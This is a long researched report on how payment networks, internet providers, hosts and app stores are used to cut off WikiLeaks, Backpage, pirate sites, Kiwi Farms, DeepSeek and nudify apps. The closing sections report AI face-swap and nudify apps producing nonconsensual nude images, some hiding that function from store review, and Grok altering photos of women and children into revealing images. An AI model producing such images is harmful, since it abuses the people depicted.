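At the end of November 2010, WikiLeaks began releasing leaked American diplomatic cables from a collection of about 250,000. Within about ten days, PayPal, MasterCard and Visa had stopped handling donations to it. Bank of America and Western Union also cut it off. No court had ordered any of this. In January 2011, the US Treasury said it did not have the evidence to put WikiLeaks on a sanctions list.

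WikiLeaks said in October 2011 that the blockade had destroyed 95% of its revenue, and it suspended publishing to raise money. The figure is self-reported, and donations would probably have fallen anyway as news coverage of the cables declined, but the loss was clearly serious. Donors get nothing in return for extra trouble, so even a small obstacle may stop a donation.

Donating to WikiLeaks became easier over time. Supporters could still send bank transfers, and from June 2011 they could give Bitcoin. In 2012 a French association began taking card donations on WikiLeaks' behalf, and that December a new American charity, the Freedom of the Press Foundation, began collecting for several publishers, including WikiLeaks. To stop those donations, a card company would have had to cut off a press-freedom charity as well.

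The legal challenge that succeeded came from Iceland. DataCell, a company that collected donations for WikiLeaks, had a contract with Valitor, which processed Visa and MasterCard payments there. Valitor ended the service in July 2011, almost as soon as it had begun. A Reykjavik court ruled in 2012 that this was a breach of contract, and in April 2013 Iceland's Supreme Court agreed and ordered Valitor to reopen the account or pay a daily penalty. In 2019, eight years after the cutoff, another judgment awarded DataCell and WikiLeaks' publishing company about 1.2 billion krónur, roughly $10 million. The courts relied on ordinary contract law, so the result helped only a customer whose contract Valitor had broken.

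The blockade also worried people who were not supporters of WikiLeaks. In 2012 a European Parliament committee called for objective rules on when card companies may refuse a business, in a resolution that EFF, an American digital-rights group, quotes with approval. The committee expected more and more European companies to depend on accepting cards.

### Operation Choke Point

The Justice Department started Operation Choke Point in 2013, originally to target fraud. Fraudsters who have tricked people out of their bank details need a bank to withdraw the money, and some banks kept processing these withdrawals despite many complaints. In January 2014 Four Oaks Bank in North Carolina agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle allegations that it had ignored warning signs and let a payment processor move money for fraudulent merchants. Cases like this are the best argument for the programme, because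 there were real victims, the merchants could change names faster than prosecutors could find them, and existing law against bank fraud was enough to pursue the banks.

The trouble came from a list of examples of merchants "associated with high-risk activity", published in 2011 by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many American banks. The list put sellers of guns, ammunition and coins alongside Ponzi schemes. In the post *Turning Credit Cards into Comprehensive Financial Surveillance*, Stout and the gun-control critic David Kopel argue that banks rightly took the list as a threat, since a hostile examiner can ruin a bank that has broken no law. They cite a Maryland ammunition dealer whom banks turned away, giving only its industry as the reason.

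The post is advocacy, and it exaggerates in saying that the FDIC admitted the operation was illegal. Payday lenders sued the agency in 2014. A federal judge allowed part of their case to proceed but later denied them a preliminary injunction. When the FDIC settled in 2019, it conceded only that some employees had treated payday lenders in ways inconsistent with its policies. By then the FDIC had long since withdrawn the list, and the Justice Department had declared the operation over in August 2017.

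Nobody seems to have established how many lawful businesses lost accounts because of it. Banks rarely explain why they close an account, and a nervous compliance officer can close one without a written order.

### A sheriff writes to Visa

Backpage was a classified-ad website whose adult section ran thinly disguised ads for prostitution, some for trafficked children. Federal law largely shielded websites from liability for what their users posted. Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, had already sued a similar site, Craigslist, and lost. In June 2015 he wrote to Visa and MasterCard on official letterhead, demanding that they stop allowing their cards to be used for Backpage ads. Both complied within about two days.

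Backpage sued, and that November a federal appeals court ordered Dart to stop. In *Backpage.com v. Dart*, Judge Richard Posner wrote that the sheriff had proceeded "not by litigation but instead by suffocation". Under the ruling, a sheriff may criticise a website or ask others to shun it, but may not use threats of legal consequences to make a company stop serving a lawful publisher. Posner noted that the section also carried lawful advertisements and that the card ban covered the rest of the site too.

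The ruling restrained the sheriff, but it could not make the card companies return, and they didn't. Backpage kept operating for more than two years. When its chief executive pleaded guilty in 2018, he admitted that the company had disguised card payments by running them through businesses with no visible connection to it, much as the poker companies allegedly had. The FBI shut the site down that April.

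In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously endorsed the same principle in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*. The association had accused a New York financial regulator of pressuring insurers and banks to drop it after a school shooting. The justices held that officials may not coerce private companies in order to punish speech they dislike, and that the association's allegations, if true, described such coercion. In 2025 an appeals court nonetheless dismissed the claim against the regulator personally, because the law had not been clear enough in 2018, when the alleged coercion took place. Officials who coerce companies may therefore lose in court without paying damages, and the customer may still be without a bank.

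### Pornhub's cards

These rulings bind governments, but they do not stop a newspaper columnist or a campaign group from asking Visa to drop a customer, or stop Visa from agreeing.

On 4 December 2020 the New York Times published Nicholas Kristof's account of children whose abuse had been filmed and uploaded to Pornhub, where the videos kept reappearing after removal. Six days later Visa and Mastercard stopped payments on the site. Within four more days Pornhub had taken down every video from unverified users, about ten million. Legislatures and courts rarely act that fast, and every extra day mattered to people whose abuse was on the site.

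Pornhub survived the loss of card payments because most visitors paid nothing and much of its revenue came from advertising. The pressure worked because the site's owner was a large company that wanted to accept cards again and could change how it did business, whereas a pill seller had no similar changes to offer Visa. The cut-off also hurt performers who had broken no rules and had relied on the site for income.

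A court added to the pressure in July 2022, when a federal judge in California let a woman proceed with a claim against Visa over a video of her as a child. The judge reasoned that Visa had allegedly known what was on the owner's sites and kept their payments open. Within a week Visa suspended card payments for advertising on those sites. The ruling decided only that the claim could go forward, but payment firms would see from it and *Dart* that they could be sued for keeping a customer and very rarely for dropping one.

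### Games that nobody had banned

In July 2025 Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, urged payment companies to act against games depicting rape and incest. Steam, the largest shop for computer games, removed hundreds of titles and told developers not to publish anything that might break its payment firms' rules. The smaller shop itch.io hid much of its adult content from search. Payment firms had also pressed AI image sites such as Civitai. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* notes that people had used models there to make sexual images of real people without consent. Unlike those images, the games had harmed no specific person.

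Naomi Clark, who chairs New York University's game design department, told 404 Media that few people would defend the games Steam removed. She was more concerned that no one knew which categories were forbidden. On itch.io, the new filter hid games without sexual content because their makers had honestly marked them as sensitive. One was *Consume Me*, a prize-winning autobiographical game about a teenager's eating disorder. Clark attributed the difference between the two stores partly to their size. Valve, the company behind Steam, had the staff to remove games selectively, while itch.io's small team had to act quickly or risk losing payments altogether.

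It was hard to find out who had made the decision. Mastercard said it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions. Valve replied that its payment processors had cited Mastercard's rule against transactions that could damage its brand. Each company could attribute the decision to another, and developers had no contract with the payment firms the shop relied on. Mastercard also keeps a list of merchants whose accounts banks have closed. Other banks must consult this list, and getting off it is notoriously difficult.

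EFF gives examples of similar private rules on things other than sex. Payment companies agreed with law enforcement in 2005 to stop handling online cigarette sales, including lawful ones. They also refused Canadian pharmacies that required prescriptions, while rogue pharmacies that lied about their business still got paid. That refusal pushed buyers towards more dangerous sellers, as the gambling act had done.

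### The fair-banking order

Knight and Mitchell argue in *Private Policies and Public Power* that banks are not ordinary businesses, free to choose their customers. Governments give banks deposit insurance, the expectation of a bailout and charters that keep competitors out, all to support lawful commerce. On this view, a bank that withholds its services to change what other industries do is using public power for private ends. One of their proposals is to require banks to promise not to do this as a condition of being a bank. They accept that this is the remedy that would most harm banks' freedom of association.

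The White House took up much of this argument on 7 August 2025, in an executive order titled "Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans". It condemned denying services because of a customer's politics, religion or lawful business, and told regulators to look for banks that had turned people away on these grounds. It also gave regulators 180 days to remove from their guidance "reputation risk", the idea that an unpopular customer is a danger to the bank.

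Regulators had already begun dropping reputation risk from their supervision in spring 2025. That October, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, proposed a rule that would bar their examiners from penalising a bank over reputation risk or pressing it to close a lawful customer's account. In December, the OCC published preliminary findings that the nine largest national banks had restricted some lawful industries between 2020 and 2023, including oil, firearms, tobacco and adult entertainment. The order has less power over Visa and Mastercard, which are not banks, and the game developers' troubles began with card-network rules.

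In a previous attempt, the OCC finished a "fair access" rule in January 2021 but shelved it two weeks later, after the administration changed. The states have split over guns in the same way. Banks use merchant codes to block bets, and since 2022 an international standard has included a separate code for gun shops. Stout counts three states that require the gun shop code and 19 that forbid it.

None of this has weakened the card networks' ability to refuse a payment. Merchants need cards at least as much as they did in 2010, and the networks have had fifteen more years to improve their monitoring. But an examiner who might have questioned a bank in 2013 for serving an ammunition dealer may now question it for refusing to. Brand owners' private agreements with the card networks avoided such a reversal because no political party defended counterfeiters. When the people refused service have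 the support of voters and legislators, informal pressure can end as quickly as it began, because a new administration has no statute to repeal.

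## Blocking and unhosting websites: piracy and Kiwi Farms

Losing card payments does little harm to a website that doesn't depend on its visitors' money. In 2016, Visa, Mastercard and PayPal dropped Kiwi Farms, a forum notorious for organised harassment, but it kept growing for another six years. Most pirate film sites are free to use. To stop sites like these, courts, regulators and campaigners have turned to the firms that connect a website to its visitors.

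### Which firms can make a site unreachable

| Firm | What it does | Effect if it refuses | How the site or its users get round this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access provider, such as BT or Cox | Connects households to the internet | Its own customers cannot open the site in the usual way | Users change a setting, or the site changes its address |
| Domain registrar | Registers the site's name | The name stops working everywhere | The operator registers another name and tells users |
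| Host | Keeps the site's files on its servers | The site goes offline everywhere | The operator restores a backup at another host |
| Protection service, such as Cloudflare | Hides the server's location and filters out floods of junk traffic | The site stays up until someone attacks it | The operator finds or builds other protection |
| Transit network, such as Zayo | Carries traffic between smaller networks | Traffic that relied on that network does not arrive | The operator sends traffic through other networks |

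A new domain name costs far less than the bank accounts that pill sellers lost. A service that protects against denial-of-service attacks can be harder to replace, because anyone can pay a booter (an attack-for-hire service) about ten dollars to knock an unprotected site offline.

Most court orders go to access providers, because pirate sites tend to choose hosts in countries that ignore foreign courts. *The Benefits and Costs of Website-Blocking Legislation* (Marcus, Bogucki and Griffith, 2026) describes how the blocking works. When someone types a web address, a directory called the Domain Name System (DNS) translates it into the numerical address of a server. The access provider can set its directory to return no address for a listed site. It can also stop carrying traffic to that address, or inspect the traffic as it passes.

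Each method has a weakness. Users can switch to another company's directory in seconds, and the main browsers can encrypt the lookup so that the access provider can't see it. Blocking a numerical address often cuts off unrelated websites that share it. Inspection fails when the traffic is encrypted. A virtual private network (VPN), which sends a user's traffic through a server elsewhere, bypasses most blocks. Nord Security, which sells a VPN, requested and supported the study, but these technical points are not controversial.

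### One site, then 19, then 53

The Pirate Bay was the best-known index of files shared through BitTorrent, a system in which users copy pieces of a file from one another. After Dutch courts ordered access providers to block the site, Poort, Leenheer and colleagues surveyed consumers and monitored BitTorrent traffic. Their paper, *Baywatch*, found that a small group downloaded less or claimed to have stopped, but the percentage of the Dutch population downloading from illegal sources did not change. TorrentFreak (2014), a file-sharing news site, reported that these findings helped persuade a court to lift the block. Dutch courts ordered the block again in 2017.

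Britain provides a better test, because its courts ordered three blocks of increasing size. Internet providers with 98% of the market blocked The Pirate Bay in 2012, 19 more sites in November 2013 and another 53 in November 2014. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) uses data from a company that pays people to let it track their browsing. The data include records of 24,620 individuals for the 2014 block, but only averages for ten groups of users for each earlier block.

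The blocks applied to nearly everyone, so the researchers had no unaffected group for comparison. Instead, they compared heavy users of the blocked sites with people who had rarely or never visited them. If both groups would otherwise have changed their habits at the same rate, any extra change among the heavy users measures the effect of the block. The 2014 estimate was that the block raised a person's visits to paid streaming services by about 1% for each monthly visit they had previously made to the blocked sites. Someone who had made ten such visits a month would therefore use paid services about 11% more than if the block had not affected them.

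| Block | Visits to blocked sites | Visits to other pirate sites | Visits to paid streaming services |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, one site | Down 80–95% | Up at other BitTorrent sites | No lasting change |
| 2013, 19 sites | Down 80–90% | Down at file-storage sites, no clear change at BitTorrent sites | Up 8% |
| 2014, 53 sites | Down 88% | Down | Up 7–12% |

The percentages for paid services apply only to people who had used the blocked sites, and they represent few visits. After the 2014 block, these people averaged 2.37 visits a month to paid services. The block accounted for 0.155 to 0.253 visits a month of that average, or about one extra visit every four to six months. Danaher and colleagues estimate that the block brought in 44,000 to 60,000 subscribers, equal to 2–3% of Netflix's British growth over the following year.

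In the raw averages for 2014, paid visits rose from 1.0 to 3.2 a month among the 122 people who had used the blocked sites most, from 2.6 to 3.1 among the 852 people in the next group, and from 1.5 to 2.2 among those who had barely used the sites. The estimate may therefore depend heavily on the small number of people who pirated most. The researchers' centre at Carnegie Mellon University receives unrestricted funding from the film industry's trade association, although the researchers report working without outside control.

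Displacement is hard to calculate from these records. In 2012 the heaviest users of The Pirate Bay cut their monthly visits to it from 231 to 12, while their visits to other BitTorrent sites rose from 80 to 103, replacing only about a tenth of the lost visits. Some of the rest may have gone to copies of The Pirate Bay that the researchers did not track. People selected for unusually heavy use of a site in one period also tend to use it less in the next, even without a block. The 2012 block clearly failed to move people to paid services, but the evidence that it left total piracy unchanged is weaker.

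### Why blocking many sites worked better

A pirate who loses one site probably knows another. When 19 or 53 popular sites are blocked at once, the pirate may have to find an unfamiliar one, learn how to use it and risk downloading malware, which makes paying for Netflix seem like less trouble.

Danaher and colleagues also considered whether a large block frightened people away from piracy by suggesting that the authorities had become stricter. Fear should have reduced every kind of piracy, but in 2013 visits fell at unblocked file-storage sites and not at unblocked BitTorrent sites. Several of the blocked sites had linked to films on the file-storage sites, so losing them made those films harder to find, whereas BitTorrent users didn't need the links. This favours the explanation based on search costs, although BitTorrent visits were already rising among heavier users before the block, which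 makes the comparison less reliable.

British pirates also had a much more familiar legal alternative by the time of the larger blocks. Netflix launched in Britain in January 2012, four months before the Pirate Bay block, and did not reach the Netherlands until 2013. Comparing the three British blocks therefore cannot separate the effect of blocking more sites from the effect of having a better alternative.

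A case from Brazil suggests that the number of sites matters less than how good the remaining ones are. In November 2015 police shut down MegafilmesHD, a pirate streaming site with about 60 million visits a month. *From Bootleg to Binge* (Danaher, Hersh and Smith, 2025) followed 2,557 Brazilian internet users for three months before and after. Affected users made 20% more visits to similar pirate sites, but also 6% more visits to Netflix. Only one site had closed, but it was unusually convenient, with a Portuguese interface and films dubbed or subtitled in Portuguese. Students and unemployed people were the least likely to turn to Netflix, probably because of the price.

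### How long the effect lasts

The British data stop three months after each block, so they cannot show whether users returned to piracy as they discovered new sites. Later research has mostly found the same short-term effect. Marcus and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Danaher and others, which found that legal viewing rose by 8.1% and 3.1% after two waves of blocking in India and by 5.2% after one in Brazil, with no consistent movement to unblocked pirate sites. Those blocks took place between 2019 and 2021. TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds* quotes the researchers' conclusion that blocking remained effective even though the market had changed a lot since the British blocks.

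Marcus and colleagues draw a gloomier conclusion, that the effects of blocking tend to be "limited and short-lived", though they acknowledge that nobody has reliable estimates of how long the effects last. Repeated blocks may achieve less. Carnegie Mellon researchers who studied a later wave thought that the easiest pirates to convert had already left, and that those who remained were more persistent or less willing to pay, according to TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Interest in VPNs, Research Shows* (2020). The researchers still thought new blocks worthwhile, since without them people might return to piracy.

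Pirate sites adapt too, so courts have made their orders more flexible. Early orders listed fixed addresses, which sites could abandon. Under a "dynamic" order, a copyright owner can add new addresses, usually without going back to the judge. With "live" blocking, access providers cut off streams during a football match. Even such a short block can be worthwhile, because few people will pay to watch a match once it is over.

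Italy's live blocking system, Piracy Shield, gives access providers 30 minutes to block a reported address. That leaves no time for a judge to check each one, and APNIC's *An Italian case study* (2025) describes repeated mistakes, including one that disrupted Google Drive. TorrentFreak's *Sports Piracy Damages Soar in Italy Despite ‘Piracy Shield’ Blocking Efforts* reports that initial data showed little effect on legal subscriptions, while an Ipsos survey after the launch found higher losses from sports piracy. The survey can't show what would have happened without the system. As with the thousands of closed merchant accounts, the thousands of blocked addresses are not evidence of success either.

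### A legal alternative at a tolerable price

Blocking makes piracy harder, but whether people then pay depends on the legal alternatives. Marcus and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of more than 25,000 people in the European Union, in which 43% of those who used illegal sources said that lower prices might make them stop. Among those who did not use illegal sources, 44% said their main reason was that the material they wanted was available legally. Visits to sites with pirated films fell from 2.6 per internet user a month in early 2017 to 0.9 at the end of 2023, which Marcus and colleagues attribute to wider legal availability and lower prices.

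When legal options are poor, sports fans who lose a pirate stream have good reason to look for another. Broadcasters divide the rights among several subscription services and restrict them by country. The owner of one Spanish second-division football club complained that he needed multiple subscriptions to follow his own team and often couldn't watch it at all from abroad.

Copyright owners can reduce piracy by selling their films and sports matches more cheaply or more widely, but they have less incentive to do so while access providers pay for blocking. Marcus and colleagues recommend that copyright owners contribute to that cost and pay for damage when a block they requested affects the wrong site.

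### Cox v. Sony

American copyright owners tried to make internet access providers disconnect customers who pirated. Sony and other music companies sued Cox, which had received more than 160,000 notices of infringement by its customers (Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center, *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*). A jury awarded the companies $1 billion, but the US Supreme Court unanimously ruled on 25 March 2026 that Cox was not liable.

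Under the ruling, a provider is liable for contributing to a customer's infringement only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. Mann's *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider* explains that a plaintiff can prove this intent only by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement or supplied a service tailored to it, as Grokster did. Knowing that some customers infringe is not enough. Cox did neither, since it had discouraged infringement and people use an internet connection for many lawful purposes.

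The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 protects access providers from copyright damages if they have a policy of disconnecting repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances". Sony argued that the decision would make this protection pointless, because providers would face no liability for keeping those customers anyway. The Court answered that the law only created extra defences and did not imply any duty, as Loeb & Loeb's *Cox Communications Inc v Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) explains.

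An American internet access provider can therefore keep a customer it knows to be a repeat infringer without becoming liable for contributing to the infringement. It still needs a disconnection policy if it wants the 1998 law's protection, but it now needs that protection much less. Ochoa notes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the Court did not rule on vicarious liability, which applies when a firm can supervise an infringer and profits directly from the infringement. A lower court had already rejected that claim against Cox. Two justices would have left more room for suing providers that aid infringement. Mann expects the case to come up in disputes over AI systems that go wrong even though nobody designed them to.

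Under a 2001 EU directive, copyright owners can seek a court order against an intermediary, such as an internet access provider, if someone else uses its service to infringe, regardless of the intermediary's intent. British courts used such powers from 2011 and had ordered blocks on more than 125 sites by April 2015. In Italy, a government agency can order blocks without a judge's prior approval. In these systems, the court or agency decides which sites the provider must block. If Sony had won its lawsuit, by contrast, Cox would have had to decide which households should lose the internet, and would have risked enormous damages if it was too lenient.

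The United States has no comparable site-blocking law. In *Blocking Access to Foreign Pirate Sites*, Balbontin (2025) urges Congress to pass one, arguing that other countries have blocked pirate sites without harming free expression. The Italian mistakes are evidence against that claim if it means that blocking has done no harm at all. Ochoa expects copyright owners to ask Congress for help after *Cox* but doubts that Congress could satisfy all the interested parties.

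### The campaign against Kiwi Farms

The most extensive attempt to remove a website was against the forum Kiwi Farms, and no court ordered it. The forum's users targeted trans and autistic people, among others, and published their personal details. Some victims killed themselves. In August 2022, someone falsely reported a murder to send police to the home of a Canadian trans activist. She started a Twitter campaign to pressure Cloudflare, which protected the forum from cyberattacks, to drop it.

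Cloudflare at first refused to drop Kiwi Farms, saying it would rather follow court orders than public opinion. On 3 September it gave in, citing an "immediate threat to human life" and a legal process that was too slow. The forum moved to DDoS-Guard, a Russian competitor, which dropped it two days later. Another protection service and a domain provider followed. By 18 September every version of the forum was offline, including the one on the dark web, and it stayed down for about a week. It returned on 27 September, disappeared for another week in October after Zayo and other large networks refused to carry its traffic, and came back on 30 October, eight weeks after Cloudflare withdrew.

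*No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) analyses 10.1 million public posts by about 59,000 Kiwi Farms users, collected over years, together with messages from the forum's Telegram channels, estimates of web traffic and 11,076 tweets from the campaign. At the end of 2022, posts, active users and traffic were all about half their earlier level. Discussion had moved to Telegram during the outages, but most of it returned once the forum was back. Activity on the main rival forum did not change significantly.

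The campaign mostly drove away casual users, about 87% of whom left. The most active 9% of users had written four-fifths of all posts, and about half of them stayed and posted nearly as often as before. Almost 1,500 newcomers also joined, and for their first two weeks their posts scored at least twice as high as usual on an automated measure of toxicity. Vu and colleagues had no data on harassment outside the forum. If the most committed members did most of it, that harassment may have fallen less than posting did.

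Vu and colleagues conclude that the campaign failed if its aim was to close the forum. They attribute this largely to the owner, who was technically skilled and more persistent than the campaigners. Tweets peaked at nearly 900 a day in late August and had almost stopped by late September, when the activist declared the forum dead and moved on. Meanwhile, the owner found new networks to carry traffic, moved the forum to a hosting company he had founded and built his own protection against attacks. That work was demanding, but much of it did not need repeating, so the next firm's refusal of service would have less effect. Even so, the forum spent much of mid-2023 mainly on the dark web, and its return to the ordinary web that July was unstable.

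The firms were also reluctant to act, and a firm that was harder to replace than an ordinary host could be even more reluctant. In May 2023 Harica, a Greek company that issues security certificates for dark-web sites, announced that it would revoke the forum's certificates because of links between harassment and suicides. It postponed the decision a day later, after someone pointed out that only one other authority issued certificates for dark-web sites.

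Vu and colleagues doubt that a regulator could do better by getting court orders against one provider after another. Each step would take months, whereas the companies had acted within days and still failed to close the forum. They think takedowns work better when the authorities can arrest or otherwise stop the person who keeps restoring the site. The owner of Kiwi Farms had publicly condemned false police reports and other crimes, which made prosecution difficult. Other operators give up more easily. The people behind the deepfake site MrDeepFakes gave up in 2025 after a service provider dropped them. But an arrest can close a site for good without ending the trade. When the FBI shut down the drug market Silk Road and arrested its founder, buyers and sellers moved to several smaller markets.

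## App stores, DeepSeek and apps that undress people

Kiwi Farms survived by finding new hosts and then running much of its own equipment. In most countries, the maker of an iPhone app can't do the same, because Apple's App Store is the only ordinary way to put software on the phone. Android is more open, but most Android users outside China get their apps from Google Play. So when the company behind an AI app is abroad or hard to identify, regulators and campaigners tend to write to Apple and Google.

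### What a store can take away

Apple and Google review an app before listing it, and they review its updates. Later they can raise its age rating, hide it from searches, remove it or expel its developer. Each country has its own storefront, so Apple can remove an app in Italy and keep it in France.

Removing an app from a store stops new downloads there, but copies already on people's phones usually keep working. The AI model behind an app tends to run on the developer's servers, so the developer can change what the app does after review without submitting anything new. Neither store controls the websites where most AI services are also available, or the model weights that people download to their own computers. Android users can also install an app directly from the developer's website.

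### DeepSeek under three regulators

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model, and its free chatbot app became a worldwide hit. The app sent users' data to China, which alarmed privacy regulators.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, gave DeepSeek 20 days to explain what data it collected and where it stored it. The app disappeared from both app stores in Italy almost at once, but it still worked for people who had already installed it, according to Digital Watch's *Italy suspends DeepSeek AI app amid data protection concerns*. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante (2025) called this reply "entirely unsatisfactory" and ordered DeepSeek, under EU privacy law, to stop processing Italians' data. By then the app had already gone from the stores, and DeepSeek said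 it had withdrawn the app itself, according to Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing of Italian users’*. Global Trade Alert's *Italy* (2025), a trade database entry, lists the Italian block as in force, with no revocation date.

South Korea's privacy commission got further by negotiating. The Associated Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025) reported that DeepSeek agreed to pause downloads while it dealt with the commission's concerns, and that its apps left the Korean app stores on 15 February. The website stayed open, according to ThaiCERT's *South Korea Temporarily Suspends DeepSeek App Downloads Over Data Protection Concerns* (2025), and the commission could only advise existing users not to enter personal information. The commission later found that DeepSeek had transferred users' data and prompts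 without permission. Downloads resumed on 28 April, after just over ten weeks. By then DeepSeek had revised its privacy policy, issued a Korean version and accepted some of the commission's recommendations, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*.

The Berlin Data Protection Commissioner (2025) asked DeepSeek on 6 May to withdraw its apps, stop sending data to China or meet the legal conditions for sending it. DeepSeek did none of these. On 27 June the commissioner sent notices to Apple and Google under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, an EU law that lets anyone report illegal content to a platform. The platform has to review such a notice but doesn't have to agree with it. Apple and Google do not appear to have removed the app.

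Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* objects that this route makes Apple and Google decide complicated privacy disputes, and that an app could become "illegal" in one EU country and stay acceptable in a neighbouring one without any binding decision. That is a fair complaint about the procedure, but the commissioner faced a real difficulty. DeepSeek had ignored a direct request, and Apple and Google were the nearest companies that would at least respond.

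South Korea's regulator has achieved the most of the three, probably because it offered DeepSeek a way to return. Pornhub's owner had likewise changed its business in the hope of getting card payments again. A company has less reason to bargain if it says it does not operate in the country at all, as DeepSeek said of Italy.

Displacement also matters less here than it did for pirate films. Italians who switched from the app to DeepSeek's website were still sending data to China, but those who ran the downloaded weights on their own computers, or used a copy on a European company's servers, were not. That second kind of displacement solves the problem for a privacy regulator, but it would do nothing for a regulator worried about what the model can help people do.

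### Counting the apps

A "nudify" app uses AI to turn a photo of a clothed person into a nude or sexual picture. Apple and Google ban such apps. The Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, checked three times in 2026 whether the bans worked, using AI-generated pictures of women who don't exist.

In January, Tech Transparency Project's *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* listed apps that the group had found by searching for words such as "undress" and by testing a list from the broadcaster CNBC. For its April report, *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*, the group tested the top ten results for seven search terms. For its October report, *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026), it set up accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy and tested the top 15 results for 14 terms. The source for the October removals,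 which took place during that study, is a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *科技巨頭防線失守？* (2026).

| Report | Apps found | Downloads to date | Revenue to date | Apple's removals | Google's removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 47 at Apple, 55 at Google (38 in both) | 705 million | $117 million | 28 | 31 |
| April 2026 | 18 at Apple, 20 at Google | 483 million | $122 million | 15 | 7 |
| October 2026 | 135 in all | 5.5 billion | $3.9 billion | 25 | 6 |

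The January and October figures don't establish a trend, because the October researchers used more search terms, including ordinary ones like "AI photo editor". EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) notes that they also counted apps that could only add a bikini or lingerie. The October apps average about 41 million downloads each, compared with 11 million for the January apps, so many of them must be popular editing tools that most people use for something else. None of the figures measure how many real people had their photos abused, or what share of the abuse happens in store apps rather than on websites.

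Apple and Google each removed more than half of the apps on January's list, and Google did so within hours of being asked. They could evidently act quickly once somebody else had found the apps. Similarly, 404 Media had reported earlier that Apple removed three apps only after journalists sent it the links.

Few apps are known to have returned unchanged. Apple restored two of the apps it removed in January, according to techyes, which cites CNBC. More often, the developer altered the app. In April, the Tech Transparency Project found DreamFace, RemakeFace and Collart still available, or available again, in Google's store. They had produced nude images in January and no longer did, but they would put a woman in a bikini, which the researchers thought still broke Google's rules. The lawyer for a fourth app, Reface, said Google had investigated it after the January report and found it fully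 compliant.

Removing the apps meaningfully helps the people in the photos, even if it falls short of a ban. It helps less against anyone who already has an app installed. In October, the removed apps still worked on the researchers' test phones.

### Why review misses them

Apps that also have an innocent use are harder for app stores to police. Face-swapping apps put one person's face on another's body, mostly for jokes, but the same function can put a classmate's face on a naked body. *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, 2026) tested 155 such apps by hand. Of these, 109 produced nonconsensual nudes, according to Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used*, and another 16 refused some attempts but not others. Apple and Google had begun removing apps that advertised undressing, but apps that could do it without advertising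 it remained.

Some developers advertise the abusive use where store reviewers won't look. 404 Media's *Apple’s Huge “Dual Use” Face Swap App Problem Is Not Going Away* describes an app that looked harmless in Apple's store and found customers through a Reddit advertisement. Others hide the function until after installation. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, November 2026) describes a network of more than 400 apps and websites whose apps posed as ordinary tools before revealing a deepfake generator. Researchers traced the network to Chinese developers and a Hong Kong company. AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network hiding sexually abusive* (2026) reported that Apple removed 19 of the apps.

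Apple calls adding such functions after review "a malicious tactic known as bait-and-switch". Three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it about the October findings, Apple added an explicit ban on apps that generate nonconsensual intimate imagery and tightened its rules on hidden features. Google said it investigates violations that it detects or that someone reports. It had also suspended hundreds of apps in a wider investigation of deepfakes, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima.

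The reports also describe problems that bait-and-switch does not explain. In April, Google was running ads for an app with a template called "AI remove clothes", and Apple's search box suggested "image to video ai nsfw" to users who typed the first few letters. By October both companies had blocked searches for "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake", but researchers could still find the apps by using less explicit search terms.

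The Tech Transparency Project suspects that money makes the stores less vigilant, since they take up to 30% of what users pay inside an app and also sell advertising to developers. On January's figures, that share would come to at most $35 million over the lifetime of the apps, split between Apple and Google. It is hard to believe that either of these very rich companies would risk a scandal for it. Thirty percent of October's $3.9 billion, however, is over $1 billion, most of it presumably from harmless editing. Closing the last gap by banning every app that could be misused would put that income at risk and take editing apps away from a great many customers who have done nothing wrong.

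On 17 July 2026, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sent Apple and Google letters naming 13 apps. He demanded that both companies take the apps down and stop doing business with their developers within 28 days. According to Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google’s profits* (2026), his case concerns the payments the stores process, not how well they moderate content. This makes the stores resemble a card network that handles payments for a bad merchant. Other states and countries have aimed new laws at the people who make and sell sexual deepfakes.

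### Grok stays in the stores

In January 2026, users of the social network X were asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to alter photos of women, and in some cases children, so that they appeared in bikinis or underwear. X belonged to Elon Musk, one of the richest people in the world. Grok's developer, xAI, also offered the chatbot as a separate app.

Three Democratic senators, Ben Ray Luján, Ron Wyden and Ed Markey, urged Apple and Google to remove both apps, in a letter cited by *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind such images. A coalition of women's and other advocacy groups made the same demand. Both companies kept the apps listed. Britain's media regulator, the European Commission and California's attorney general opened investigations. Indonesia became the first country to block Grok, followed by Malaysia a day later and the Philippines within a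 week.

X first limited image generation to paying subscribers, which critics saw as charging for the abuse. It then said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. By early February, all three Asian countries had restored access. When the Tech Transparency Project tested the Grok app for its April report, the app rejected requests to undress women in uploaded photos.

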